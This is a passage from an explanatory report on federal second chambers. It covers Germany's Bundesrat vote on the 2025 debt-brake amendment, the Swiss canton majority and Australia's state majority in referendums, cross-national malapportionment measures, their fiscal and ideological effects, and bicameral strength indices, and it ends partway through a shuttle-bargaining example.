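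The amendment passed with 53 of 69 votes, seven more than it needed. Rahn (2025) reports in *Germany* that Brandenburg, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia abstained. A junior coalition partner opposed the plan in all four states. It was the liberal FDP in Rhineland-Palatinate and Saxony-Anhalt, and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, founded the year before, in Brandenburg and Thuringia.

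Bavaria might have abstained too, because the CSU's junior partner, the Free Voters, had objections, but it eventually voted yes. Without its six votes, the amendment would still have passed, but with only one vote more than it needed.

An agreement with the Greens helped the amendment in both chambers. The two larger parties needed Green votes for a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, and won them by promising €100 billion for climate investment. The Greens were also in six of the state governments that voted yes, which together had 28 votes. If those governments had abstained, the amendment would have received only 25 votes.

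The states gained money and more freedom to borrow. Yeni Şafak reports that they were to receive €100 billion from a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The debt brake had allowed the federal government, but not the states, to run a small structural deficit, which is a deficit that remains after adjusting for the economic cycle. Noerr's *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* explains that the amendment extended this allowance to the states.

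These gains gave every state government, whatever its size or party, a reason to approve the amendment. But the four states that abstained were entitled to the same gains. Once the majority looked safe, a divided coalition could abstain to avoid a conflict between its parties and still receive the money.

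## Referendums that need a majority of voters and a majority of states

In the Bundesrat, state governments can bargain over money and amendments until a law has enough votes. In a constitutional referendum in Switzerland or Australia, the bargaining ends before voting begins, and voters can only say yes or no. Officials count the same ballots twice, once nationally and once by canton or state. If the two counts disagree, it is because of where the yes and no voters live.

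### The Swiss canton count

Switzerland has 26 cantons but only 23 canton votes, because six cantons have half a vote each. Swissinfo's *Majority of the cantons* lists them as Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft and the two Appenzells. A canton's vote goes entirely to the side that wins there, however narrowly. A proposal needs at least 12 canton votes, because 11.5 is a tie.

Every constitutional amendment needs both majorities, whether it comes from parliament or from a popular initiative, which citizens can launch with 100,000 signatures. Joining a supranational community or a collective security organisation also needs both. Ordinary laws and most treaties need only a majority of voters, and usually go to a referendum only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures.

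The rule dates from the founding of the federal state in 1848. The year before, the more populous liberal cantons had defeated the Sonderbund, an alliance of Catholic conservative cantons, in a civil war. According to *Föderalismus contra Demokratie* (Sager and Vatter, 2013), the founders wanted to keep the winners from outvoting the losers.

Ten proposals have won a majority of voters but failed because they did not win a majority of cantons. Sager and Vatter counted nine up to March 2013, and the tenth followed in 2020. The yes vote ranged from 50.2 to 55.4 percent. Three other proposals, in 1910, 1957 and 2002, won a majority of cantons but failed because most voters rejected them.

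Ten cases is a small number. Schwyn (2011), of the Federal Statistical Office, compared the first eight with 570 federal votes, though many of those votes did not require a canton majority. Failed amendments are a better comparison. *Institutions and outcomes of Swiss federalism* reports that almost a third of the 140 amendments parliament proposed between 1848 and 1997 failed. Seven of those roughly 45 amendments failed only because of the canton count.

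The rule may also have effects that don't show up in the count of defeats. Sager and Vatter think it matters most before the vote, when the government and parliament weaken a proposal to satisfy reluctant cantons. This is plausible but hard to measure.

Disagreements between the two counts have also become more common. Seven of the first nine happened in roughly the four decades before 2013. Sager and Vatter attribute this mainly to uneven population growth, since Zurich had grown fivefold since the mid-nineteenth century while Appenzell Innerrhoden had hardly changed. The Swiss newspaper Blick (2020) reports that one Appenzell vote used to be equal to 11 Zurich votes and is now equal to nearly 40.

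### The votes of 2013 and 2020

| | Family policy article, March 2013 | Responsible business initiative, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Parliament | Citizens |
| Yes votes nationally | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| Canton votes in favour | 10 | 8.5 |
| Canton votes against | 13 | 14.5 |

The family policy article would have required the federal government and the cantons to help people combine family life with work or training. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, the French-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino clearly approved it, and the small cantons of central Switzerland clearly rejected it. Results in the other German-speaking cantons were close, but the yes side lost most of them. In the canton of Bern, for example, rural voters outvoted the city. The many yes votes in the cantons that narrowly rejected the article added to the national total but not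 to the number of cantons in favor.

The 2020 initiative would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they controlled abroad. Strasser (2022) reports in *Konzernverantwortung* that 69 percent of voters in Jura supported it, compared with 32 percent in Schwyz and Nidwalden. Opponents ran a short, intense campaign and concentrated on smaller cantons that mattered for the required majority of cantons.

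The canton result of 14.5 to 8.5 was much closer than it looks. The results in the Bundesamt für Statistik's *Volksinitiative «Für verantwortungsvolle Unternehmen»* show that about 3,000 voters could have reversed it by changing sides, if they had lived in Glarus, Schaffhausen, Uri and Appenzell Innerrhoden. Reversing the popular majority would have taken about 18,000 of the 2.56 million voters.

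The law still changed after the initiative's defeat, because Parliament had prepared a weaker law to take effect if it failed. The National Council, the lower chamber, wanted that law to include liability rules. The Council of States, where each full canton has two seats and each half-canton one, wanted only reporting duties for parent companies, and its version prevailed. The chamber that gives cantons nearly equal weight therefore had more influence over the weaker law, and the canton count then caused that law to apply.

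### How few voters can block a proposal

Blocking a proposal takes 11.5 canton votes. In 2020, the group of cantons with that many votes and the fewest voters cast 18.3 percent of all ballots. If half the voters in each of these cantons had voted no, their votes, 9.2 percent of the national total, would have blocked the initiative even if everyone else in the country had voted yes. Sager and Vatter give a similar figure of about 9 percent of eligible voters.

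Such a coalition is very unlikely, because it would have to include both Jura and Schwyz, which voted at opposite extremes in 2020. Sager and Vatter therefore consider the actual blocking minority more important, and put it at less than 18 percent of voters in a 1994 referendum on easier naturalisation for young foreigners. In 2020, no voters in the cantons that rejected the initiative made up 24 percent of all voters. Those cantons had 14.5 votes, but only 11.5 were needed to block the initiative. In the least populous combination of these cantons with enough votes, no voters made up about 14 percent of all voters.

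Even these figures can be misleading, because they leave out opponents in the cantons that voted yes. In total, 49.3 percent of voters opposed the initiative. The canton count let a large minority defeat a very small majority, which is less dramatic than a veto by 9 or 14 percent.

### Australia's section 128

Section 128 of the Australian Constitution requires a referendum to win a national majority of voters and a majority of voters in at least four of the six states. The Australian Electoral Commission explains that votes in the territories count only towards the national majority. Section 128 also prevents a state's share of seats in parliament from being reduced unless a majority of its own voters agree. This veto resembles the guarantee of equal Senate seats in the US Constitution.

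The requirement for a majority of states is stricter than it sounds because Australia has only six. The Tally Room, an Australian elections website, points out that four out of six is two thirds, whereas a federation of twenty states would need only eleven. Switzerland requires 12 of 23 canton votes, or 52 percent. Even so, the smallest share of voters that could in theory block a proposal is similar in both countries. Tasmania, South Australia and Western Australia have about a fifth of Australia's people, so half of their voters, about 10 percent of the national total, could block one.

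Australians have voted on 45 proposals since 1906 and carried eight. Five more won a national majority but too few states, according to the Australian Electoral Commission.

| Year | Proposal | Yes votes nationally | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Federal power over aviation | 53.6% | Victoria, Queensland |
| 1946 | Federal power over the marketing of farm products | 50.6% | New South Wales, Victoria, Western Australia |
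| 1946 | Federal power over employment conditions | 50.3% | New South Wales, Victoria, Western Australia |
| 1977 | Senate and House elections on the same day | 62.2% | New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia |
| 1984 | Flexible Senate terms, with both elections on the same day | 50.6% | New South Wales, Victoria |

The other 32 failed proposals won neither a national majority nor four states. Twelve of them won no states, including all seven that governments have put forward since 1984. Without the state requirement, 13 of the 45 proposals would have passed instead of eight, assuming that governments had proposed the same things and both sides had campaigned the same way.

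Without the requirement for a majority of states, 29 percent of national referendums would have succeeded instead of 18 percent. Kildea (2025) found that referendums on the states' own constitutions succeed about four times as often as national ones. Since 1977, voters have approved eight of the nine state referendums held. State referendums do not need a second majority, but the federal record suggests that this explains only a small part of the difference.

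Three of the five proposals in the table won exactly half of the states. In 1974, on the same day as the double dissolution election, Whitlam's government held a referendum on lowering the requirement from a majority of states to half of them. The proposal won 48 percent of the vote and carried only New South Wales, so it would have failed even under the lower requirement.

The defeat of the 1977 proposal is the hardest for defenders of the state count to justify, since 62 percent is far above any yes vote that the Swiss cantons have overridden. But all five proposals would have either given the federal government more power or changed how Australians elect the Senate, so the states had an obvious interest in them. The states also did not always divide by size. In 1937 New South Wales, the most populous state, was among the four that voted no.

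### Whom the canton count protects

A parliamentary document reproduced by entscheidsuche.ch (1995) defends the canton majority as protection for minorities and smaller cantons. It argues that the populous cantons of the central lowlands would otherwise outvote the poorer mountain and outlying regions, which would gradually become alienated from the federation. It adds that the canton count can realistically stop a proposal only when the popular majority is between 50 and 55 percent.

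Sager and Vatter tested the claim by looking at which cantons helped stop the first nine proposals. The table adds the 2020 vote to their count.

| Cantons | Times they refused a proposal that voters had approved |
|---|---|
| Schwyz, Aargau, both Appenzells | 10 of 10 |
| Lucerne, Uri, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Schaffhausen | 9 of 10 |
| Glarus, Zug, St. Gallen, Valais | 8 of 10 |
| Bern, Geneva, Basel-Landschaft | 2 of 10 |
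| Basel-Stadt, Ticino, Neuchâtel | 1 of 10 |
| Zurich | 0 of 10 |
| Jura, a canton since 1979 | 0 of 5 |

The rule still serves its original purpose surprisingly well. Every canton of the old Catholic alliance except Fribourg rejected at least eight of the ten proposals. But the rule does little for the linguistic minorities. Jura, which is small and French-speaking, has lost every time, while Aargau, which cast the fourth-highest number of ballots in 2020, has always won. The rule helps cantons that agree with the conservative, German-speaking ones, whatever their population.

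Ticino and the six cantons with French-speaking majorities have seven canton votes, or 30 percent of the total, and cast 27 percent of the ballots in 2020. The canton count gives them slightly more weight than the popular count, but they need 4.5 more votes from other cantons to block a proposal.

Critics also argue that migration has changed whom the rule protects. During industrialisation many people left the countryside for the cities, and about three quarters of the Swiss now live in or around cities. Sager and Vatter point out that city dwellers can be outvoted twice, first by rural voters in their own canton and then by the small cantons. Roger Nordmann, a Social Democratic member of parliament, told Blick that the canton majority may have been legitimate in 1848 but now gives backward positions a structural advantage.

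Migration alone does not settle the argument, because it also made the rural population a smaller minority, which might need more protection than before. The objection about language is stronger. If the rule is meant to protect minorities in general, it is hard to justify when it regularly helps one of them defeat the others.

### Proposals to change the canton count

Most proposed reforms would still count cantons as well as voters but limit when the cantons can override the voters. The table shows four of these reforms applied to the votes of 2013 and 2020.

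| Proposed rule | Family policy article, 2013 | Responsible business initiative, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cantons can override voters only by a two-thirds majority | Passes | Passes |
| A yes vote of 52.5% is enough without the cantons | Passes | Fails |
| A yes vote of 55% is enough without the cantons | Fails | Fails |
| The larger of the two opposing majorities prevails | Fails | Fails |

Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Diverse Reformideen*, proposed the 55 percent rule and acknowledged that it would not have saved the family policy article. Under the last rule, proposed by the political scientist Wolf Linder, the article would also have failed in 2013, because the 56.5 percent of canton votes against it exceeded the 54.3 percent of voters in favour.

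Any of these reforms would need a majority of cantons, including some that benefit from the present rule. None has come close to being adopted. Année Politique Suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics, records that the National Council voted 97 to 69 in 2003 to reject one attempt to weaken the canton majority requirement.

### The dispute over the European Union agreements

Switzerland signed a new package of agreements with the European Union in March 2026. Parliament now has to decide whether the package needs the approval of the cantons as well as the voters.

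The Federal Council, the Swiss government, thinks a majority of voters is enough to approve the new agreements with the EU. Watson's *Ständemehr für Abstimmung über EU-Verträge* (2026) explains that under this plan opponents would have to collect 50,000 signatures to force a vote. The government argues that the agreements do not meet the constitution's criteria for a compulsory referendum. Its supporters add that two earlier packages of EU agreements did not need a majority of cantons.

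Those who want both majorities say that the package changes the legal order too much to leave out the cantons. They also argue that its rules on the free movement of people conflict with a constitutional article on controlling immigration. That article comes from a 2014 popular initiative, which won 50.3 percent of the vote and 14.5 canton votes. Legal experts disagree on whether they conflict, according to cash.ch's *Das Ständemehr zum EU-Paket wird zum Zankapfel*.

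In its autumn session, the Council of States rejected the government's plan by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions. The Council instead approved two alternatives, according to cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*: a special compulsory referendum and a constitutional amendment tied to the package. Both would require a majority of cantons. Tiana Moser, a member from Zurich, called the demand "pure political calculation". Only the right-wing Swiss People's Party voted for it as a bloc, but many members from the centre and centre-right also voted for it. The only supporter on the left, the Green Mathias Zopfi, comes from Glarus, one of the smallest cantons.

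Two National Council committees disagree on whether the EU package should require a double majority of voters and cantons. The committee on political institutions supported a double majority on 16 November, according to *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III* (Meier, 2026). Two days later the foreign affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 for a majority of voters alone. The full chamber is due to debate the question in December. According to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*, no final decision from parliament is expected before the end of the year and no popular vote before 2028.

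The choice of rule could easily decide the outcome. In 1992 voters narrowly rejected joining the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some non-members, while the cantons rejected it clearly. No proposal with more than 55.4 percent of the popular vote has ever failed on the canton count, so requiring a majority of cantons would matter most if the package won a smaller share than that. Members of parliament therefore have a fairly good idea of which side each rule helps as they choose between them.

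A separate popular initiative, the Kompass initiative, would require both majorities for treaties of this kind. Its retroactive clause could overturn the agreements even after a majority of voters had approved them.

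## Unequal upper chambers around the world

The United States, Australia, Germany and Switzerland are all wealthy countries, but some of the most unequal upper chambers are in Latin America. Comparing more federations helps separate the effects of unequal representation from the peculiarities of one country's politics.

### The most and least unequal chambers

Of the 78 countries that Samuels and Snyder studied, 25 had upper chambers they could measure. *The territorial aspect of second chambers in Latin American federal countries* (Fernandes, 2022) reproduces several of the scores. Argentina's Senate had the highest malapportionment index, at 49 percent, followed by Brazil's at 40 percent. The US Senate ranked fifth at 36 percent, and Mexico's ranked thirteenth at 23 percent, just below the Latin American average of 25 percent. The Dutch, Uruguayan and Paraguayan senates had almost no malapportionment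 because they are not meant to represent territories.

Argentina gives three senators each to its 23 provinces and the city of Buenos Aires. The province of Buenos Aires, which is separate from the city, has about 38 percent of the population but only 3 of the 72 seats. That province's shortfall accounts for about 34 of the 49 points in Argentina's index.

Mexico also elects three senators per state, but it fills another 32 of its 128 seats from national party lists. Counting those seats as distributed by population lowers the index by a quarter, from about 31 percent.

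Samuels and Snyder found that upper chambers were more malapportioned in large countries and in federations. The result for federations is unsurprising, since they often give their units equal seats. Lower chambers were more malapportioned where each district elected a single member, but country size made no difference to them.

The lower chamber in a two-chamber system is supposed to represent people equally, but in Latin America it is often unequal too. Bruhn, Gallego and Onorato (2010), in *Legislative Malapportionment and Institutional Persistence*, report that Brazilian states with 42 percent of the population have 51 percent of the lower chamber's seats. Representatives of a minority of Brazilians could therefore, in principle, pass a bill in both chambers. *Representing Different Constituencies*, a comparison of Latin America's two-chamber legislatures, concludes that the senates reinforce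 the malapportionment of the lower chambers.

### Why the rankings change with the measure

Moran applied five measures to 49 upper chambers in 2022. The constitutions of 84 countries provided for an upper chamber, but she left out chambers that were filled entirely by appointment or inheritance, were elected at several levels, or did not yet exist. She calls the work an early version, so the exact ranks may change.

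| Measure | United States | Rank among the 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Malapportionment index | 36% | 9th |
| People in the largest unit for each person in the smallest | 74 | 5th |
| Gap between the largest and smallest units, in multiples of an ideal district | 6.26 | 6th |
| Smallest share of seats that a population majority can hold | 18% | 5th |

The ratio of 74 is slightly higher than the 69 implied by the 2020 census. The index is the same as in 2001, so the US Senate probably fell from fifth to ninth because the comparison now includes more chambers.

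In Indonesia, a majority of the people can hold as little as 12 percent of the upper chamber's seats, the lowest share Moran found. Argentina, the Dominican Republic and the Republic of the Congo are also more unequal than the United States on this measure. These figures don't account for the chambers' powers. Indonesia's upper chamber cannot veto laws, so its inequality has less effect than the same inequality would have in the US Senate.

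Two imaginary chambers show why the rankings differ. Each has ten units with one seat apiece. In the first, nine units have 11 percent of the population each and the tenth has 1 percent. The largest units have 11 times the population of the smallest, but the malapportionment index is only 9 percent because just one unit's share of seats is far from its share of the population. In the second, five units have 16 percent each and the other five have 4 percent each. The ratio falls to 4, while the index rises to 30 percent. A majority of six units can represent as little as 36 percent of the people in the second chamber, compared with at least 56 percent in the first.

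The upper chambers of Algeria, Cameroon and Kazakhstan are more like the first chamber, with a high ratio between the extremes and a lower index. Those of Haiti and the Republic of the Congo are more like the second.

The United States, Argentina, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Indonesia and Spain all score high on both kinds of measure. Their constitutions allot seats to existing territories instead of districts whose borders officials can redraw. All but Indonesia's also fix the number of seats for each territory. These countries therefore cannot easily adjust representation when some territories grow faster than others.

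### Grants to overrepresented states

Studies of federal spending in the United States struggle to separate the effect of Senate seats from the effects of other characteristics of small states. Comparing federations can help because the overrepresented states and provinces differ between countries. *Representation and Regional Redistribution in Federations* (Dragu and Rodden, 2010) compared grants to states and provinces in nine countries. The data covered 24 Argentine provinces from 1980 to 2001, 27 Brazilian states from 1986 to 2001 and 32 Mexican states from 1993 to 2006. The other six countries were Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the United States.

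For each state and year, they compared grants per person and seats per person with the national averages. Where there were two chambers, they averaged the seat figures. They adjusted for population, income, land area and whether the state contained the capital. Overrepresented states received more money per person, and the effect was generally large.

The same relationship appeared whether the overrepresented states were rich or poor. Argentina and Mexico tended to overrepresent states with above-average incomes, while Brazil's most overrepresented states included several that were small and very poor. Germany's overrepresented states included the wealthy cities of Hamburg and Bremen. Poverty or a sparse population therefore cannot fully explain the relationship.

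Dragu and Rodden explain the pattern with a model in which one state proposes a tax rate and a division of the revenue. A state with more votes is more likely to make the proposal, and it can also be a more useful partner when another state makes it. In their example, five states share 15 votes. Raising the richest state's votes from three to five increases its expected payoff from 3.2 to 6.27. About four fifths of the gain comes from making the proposal more often.

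The model also predicts that grants will tend to favour poor states if every state has equal votes. A state accepts a proposal that leaves it no worse off, so a poor state's support costs less than a rich one's. Giving rich states extra representation can weaken or reverse this tendency, so equal votes for unequal populations are an unreliable way to help poor regions.

The evidence does not show how much of the money is due to upper chambers, because Dragu and Rodden averaged the chambers. They also included Canada and Spain, whose upper chambers have little power, and suggested that bargaining there may take place between governments. Fernandes argues that political parties have taken over the Latin American senates and that provinces increasingly negotiate with the central government through executive bodies instead. A province with many senators per person might therefore receive more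 money for reasons that have little to do with senate votes.

Studies of changes in representation provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, though they are not specifically about upper chambers. Dragu and Rodden cite Horiuchi and Saito's finding that central transfers per person became more equal across Japanese municipalities after the country redrew its electoral districts in 1994. Aksoy and Rodden found that small new members of the European Union received disproportionate agricultural and regional funds only after they could take full part in negotiating a multi-year budget. Permanent differences between places cannot easily explain that timing. Extra public money for overrepresented units is therefore the most general effect researchers have found, though its size varies.

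### Elite parties and income taxes in Latin America

Latin American rulers sometimes created unequal representation deliberately. Juan Perón in 1950s Argentina and Brazil's military government in the 1960s created new states that they expected to support them. Where states have equal seats, each new state adds a full set of senators, however few people live there. Before Chile's return to democracy, Augusto Pinochet's regime redesigned the lower chamber's districts to favour conservative areas, so regions with 35 percent of the population elected half of the chamber's members in 1989.

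Bruhn and colleagues tested whether such arrangements helped parties close to former dictatorships. They studied 118 regions in Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Paraguay and Uruguay, using the first lower-chamber election after each country's transition to democracy. They compared regions within the same country and adjusted for climate and geography. When a region's overrepresentation was one standard deviation higher, these parties' vote share was 6.4 to 10 percentage points higher.

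The same regions had often supported the old regimes before democracy. In Brazil's 1978 election, Chile's 1988 plebiscite on Pinochet's rule and Mexico's 1991 election, votes for the regime were higher in places that were later overrepresented. This makes it less likely that the extra seats created the parties' support.

On average, parties close to the former regimes won 33.5 percent of the votes and 39.5 percent of the seats. Bruhn and colleagues attribute the difference to malapportionment, but comparing votes with seats cannot establish that, because large parties often win more than their share of seats even when every district has the right number of seats. The evidence on where these parties were popular is more convincing than the estimate that malapportionment gained them six percentage points.

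Unequal seats may also have made democracy easier to achieve, because elites had less to fear from elections they could still influence. Bruhn and colleagues studied eleven Latin American countries from 1870 to 2000 and found that higher malapportionment generally preceded moves towards democracy. The effect was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis that allowed for permanent differences between countries. However, they also found some evidence that established democracies with more malapportionment were less likely to survive.

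According to Beramendi and colleagues, Martin Ardanaz and Carlos Scartascini found in 2013 that malapportionment may prevent governments from using personal income taxes as a major source of revenue, because it gives more power to groups that oppose these taxes. But a powerful wealthy elite may cause both low income taxes and unequal districts. The result also comes mainly from malapportionment in lower chambers, so it is weak evidence about upper chambers that give each state equal seats.

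Even if the relationship is causal, it should depend on who lives in the overrepresented places. Landowners in a small conservative province may use its extra seats to resist income taxes, but left-wing voters in a poor province could use theirs to demand higher ones.

### Whether unequal seats favour the left or the right

To measure whether malapportionment favors the left or the right, Beramendi and colleagues placed voters on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), using experts' ratings of the parties those voters chose. They then compared voters' average position with the average when each district is weighted by its number of seats.

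Suppose district A has 750 voters with an average position of 4.8, and B has 250 voters with an average of 5.2. The average voter is at 4.9. If each district has 50 seats, the average weighted by seats is 5.0, so malapportionment moves representation 0.1 points to the right.

They applied this measure to 189 lower-chamber elections in 65 democracies and 58 upper-chamber elections in 13 of those countries. Most lower-chamber effects were smaller than 0.1 points and went left about as often as right. The overrepresented regions of rural Mexico and Peru, for instance, are left-wing strongholds, while underrepresented Madrid votes for conservatives.

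Malapportionment in upper chambers usually favoured the right. Its average effect was larger than 0.02 points in 9 of the 13 countries, which is still small on a ten-point scale. Party ratings may understate the effect somewhat. In Spain's Senate, the average shift was 0.10 points according to party ratings but 0.16 when Beramendi and colleagues used voters' own positions from surveys. The main scale covers only economic policy, so it would not measure a bias on issues such as gun control or abortion.

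The general tendency towards the right is less certain than the count of countries suggests. Thirteen is a small number, and Beramendi and colleagues describe Brazil inconsistently. They list its Senate among those with the largest bias to the right, but elsewhere say that any bias is weak and to the left. They also say Australia's upper house overrepresents left-wing districts, but their list of upper-house elections does not include Australia. The study is a working paper from December 2022, which Boix lists in *Working Papers* under the title "Democracy Distorted".

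Freire, Mignozzetti and Roman studied legislative politics in Latin America and found that malapportionment had negligible effects in Brazil. A country can have a very unequal senate without a consistent ideological bias if voters in its small states divide much as voters elsewhere do.

The ideological effect of malapportionment can also change over time. According to *Malapportionment and Ideological Bias in Chilean Electoral Districts*, malapportionment favoured the right in the first elections after Chile's return to democracy but produced no ideological bias in elections from 2000 until the electoral reform of 2015. The districts remained unequal throughout, so inequality alone cannot explain the right's earlier advantage.

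Who counts as population can also affect which areas malapportionment favours. In *Who Counts*, Walter and Emmenegger (2025) studied ten advanced democracies from the 1970s to the late 2010s. Where countries allot lower-chamber seats by total population, citizens in districts with many foreign residents are better represented. In Geneva, where 40.5 percent of residents are foreigners, there is one lower-chamber member for every 25,251 citizens, compared with 32,469 for the average Swiss citizen. Counting foreign residents can therefore favour cities, although most research associates malapportionment with rural advantage.

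### How much other electoral rules matter

A legislature can misrepresent its voters even if every district has the right number of seats. Beramendi and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the average voter and the average member of parliament was due to malapportionment. In upper chambers, malapportionment accounted for more than 10 percent of the gap in about three quarters of elections, but for more than half of it in only 6 percent of elections. In lower chambers, it accounted for less than 10 percent in most elections.

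Malapportionment can account for a large share of the total gap while causing little distortion. Its share tended to be largest in elections where that gap was small, and the Czech Senate has one of the highest shares even though its districts have fairly equal populations.

Beramendi and colleagues recalculated Spain's 2015 lower-chamber election to see what would happen as seats became more equal between provinces. Spain guarantees each of its 50 provinces at least two seats and distributes most of the others by population. The researchers varied the guarantee from zero to seven seats, and at seven, practically every province had the same number. To estimate how much each rule contributed to the distortion, they also repeated the calculations with ten times as many seats in each district and without the 3 percent threshold for winning seats.

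| Seats guaranteed to each province | Malapportionment index | Distortion due to malapportionment | Due to the number of seats per district | Due to the threshold and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 85.2% |
| 2, the actual rule | 10% | 22.5% | 49.1% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 13.2% |
| 7, practically equal seats | 33.9% | 46.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% |

The number of seats per district matters because small parties have little chance of winning where there are only a few seats. With nearly the same number of seats for each province, the malapportionment index was similar to the US Senate's. Malapportionment moved representation 0.13 points to the right, but the number of seats per district contributed slightly more to the total distortion. These figures come from one election in one country, and voters might have chosen differently under other rules. But they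 fit Australia's experience. Its Senate is unequal but elected proportionally, which brings parties' shares of seats closer to their shares of votes than in the House.

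## What makes a second chamber strong and how deadlocks are ended

Unequal seats matter less in a chamber without a veto, such as Indonesia's. Their effect also depends on whether the chamber's members want something different from the lower chamber's members, and on what happens when the two chambers disagree.

### Lijphart's two tests

As George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money explain in *Bicameralism* (1997), the political scientist Arend Lijphart considers a two-chamber system strong if its chambers are both symmetric, with roughly equal powers, and incongruent, with different political compositions.

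He later turned this into a scale. A country scores 4 for passing both tests, 3 for passing one and 2 for passing neither, while a country with a single chamber scores 1. The table gives his scores for seven federations. The last column shows the share of upper-chamber seats that belonged to the best-represented tenth of the population around 2000. In a proportional chamber, that share would be 10 percent.

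| Country | Powers of the two chambers | Composition | Score | Seats of the best-represented tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Equal | Different | 4 | 40% |
| Switzerland | Equal | Different | 4 | 38% |
| Australia | Nearly equal | Different | 4 | 29% |
| Germany | Nearly equal | Different | 4 | 24% |
| Canada | Unequal | Different | 3 | 33% |
| India | Unequal | Different | 3 | 15% |
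| Austria | Unequal | Similar | 2 | 12% |

The Canadian Senate can reject any ordinary bill, but it fails Lijphart's first test because the prime minister chooses the senators, and Lijphart thinks that a chamber without elected members lacks real political influence. The German Bundesrat passes, although its members are not elected to it, because they are ministers in the state governments. Catapano (2011), in *Upper Legislative Houses*, objects that combining legal powers with electoral legitimacy makes it unclear where a chamber's strength comes from. He prefers the approach of Giovanni Sartori, who looked at whether an upper chamber has a veto and how large a majority the lower chamber needs to override it.

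India is a borderline case on the second test. Its upper chamber, the Rajya Sabha, gives states seats roughly in line with their populations. Lijphart still considers the chambers different because state legislatures elect most Rajya Sabha members by proportional representation, while voters elect the lower chamber, the Lok Sabha, in single-member districts. Catapano, however, classes the two chambers as congruent.

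The test of composition also misses changes in party control. Germany always scores 4, yet its chambers need their mediation committee far more often when rival parties control them. Tsebelis's theory of veto players, the people or parties who must agree to a change, explains this better. In his account, a chamber's effective power can change with its party balance even if its legal powers stay the same.

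### Whether a chamber uses its powers

The British House of Lords shows how a chamber's behaviour can change while its powers do not. Both before and after a reform in 1999, the Lords could delay most bills for about a year and financial bills for a month. The reform removed 667 members, leaving mostly members whom prime ministers had appointed for life, plus 92 hereditary members and 26 bishops. Before the reform, 301 of the 640 hereditary members registered to attend sat as Conservatives and 19 as Labour.

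Matthew Flinders applied Lijphart's tests and lowered Britain's score from 2.5 to 1.75. He concluded that removing most hereditary members from the House of Lords had weakened it, because its composition was now closer to that of the House of Commons. Russell (2010) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, arguing that members might feel more entitled to oppose the government once most hereditary members had left and no party dominated the chamber. The most visible evidence for her view is the number of votes that governments lost in the Lords.

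| Period | Party in government | Government defeats per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1979 | Labour | 75 |
| 1979–1997 | Conservative | 11 to 15 |
| 1997–1999, before the reform | Labour | 27 |
| 1999–2001, after the reform | Labour | 24 |
| 2001–2005 | Labour | 63 |
| 2005–2007 | Labour | 43 |

The figures only partly support Russell's argument. Government defeats in the Lords hardly changed in the first two years after the reform and then more than doubled. But the Labour governments of the 1970s, which had a tiny majority in the Commons or none, had lost even more often to the unreformed Lords. The Commons can also reverse a defeat. Russell acknowledges these problems, so she also used surveys of members and 70 interviews to examine how ministers responded to the Lords.

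Greater confidence among members is a plausible reason for the increase in government defeats after 2001, though Labour's anti-terrorism laws and hospital reforms may also have provoked more resistance. A change in party numbers cannot easily explain the increase. Before the reform, the Conservatives dominated the chamber and could defeat Labour more easily, but they often held back. Afterwards they needed more help from other members, yet the government lost more often.

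Russell's later article *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013) added legitimacy as a third dimension, alongside powers and composition. *A new index of bicameralism* (Mueller, Vatter and Dick, 2022) reports her finding that people can regard an unelected chamber as legitimate and question the legitimacy of an elected one. Critics of the elected Australian Senate, for example, object that Tasmania has as many senators as New South Wales.

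Mueller and colleagues tried to measure the legitimacy of second chambers in 14 countries. A chamber earned one point for including voters or regional governments directly, one for the quality of its debates, and one if nobody had seriously tried to abolish or transform it. Switzerland scored 3, Germany and the United States 2, Australia 1, and Canada and Austria 0. In a 2005 survey, 91 percent of Austrian respondents did not know what their second chamber was for.

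Most of the scores do not rest on such surveys, because nobody has asked comparable questions across countries. A single expert rated the debates. The point awarded for a lack of reform attempts is also hard to interpret. The United States receives it, but critics there may consider reform hopeless because the Constitution so strongly protects each state's equal representation in the Senate.

Mueller and colleagues added these points to Lijphart's scores because bodies that many people consider illegitimate still make important decisions. Multiplying would make more sense if a chamber could use its powers only when people considered it legitimate, and it would reduce Canada's score to zero. Canada's experience supports adding, since its appointed senators held up a new sales tax in 1990 until Prime Minister Brian Mulroney used a constitutional provision to add eight senators.

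Across 29 wealthy democracies, a one-point rise on the new index was associated with government spending about 1.5 percent of national income lower. It was also associated with more regional autonomy, but had no clear relationship with the number of economic reforms. These associations do not establish cause or show whether legitimate chambers use their vetoes more. Russell's comparison of the Lords before and after 1999 addresses the question of veto use more directly, though for only one chamber.

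### The shuttle and the value of patience

When two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they can send it back and forth until they agree on a text, a process called the shuttle (*navette* in French). Koenig (2001) cites William Riker's argument that two chambers slow down decisions when majorities are unstable, but can quickly adopt changes that benefit both sides. Bargaining is harder when one chamber's gain is the other's loss.

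Tsebelis and Money model the shuttle as a bargaining game in which an agreement is worth less to each chamber the later it comes. The chamber that minds waiting less gets better terms. Suppose a bill would distribute €100 million, which the lower chamber wants to spend on cities and the upper chamber on rural areas. The chambers take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. The lower chamber faces an election soon, so it values an agreement in the next round at only 80 percent of the same agreement now. The upper chamber values an agreement in the next round at 90 percent.

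If both know this, the lower chamber should begin by offering the upper chamber €64.3 million and keeping €35.7 million. Each side can check that waiting would gain it nothing:

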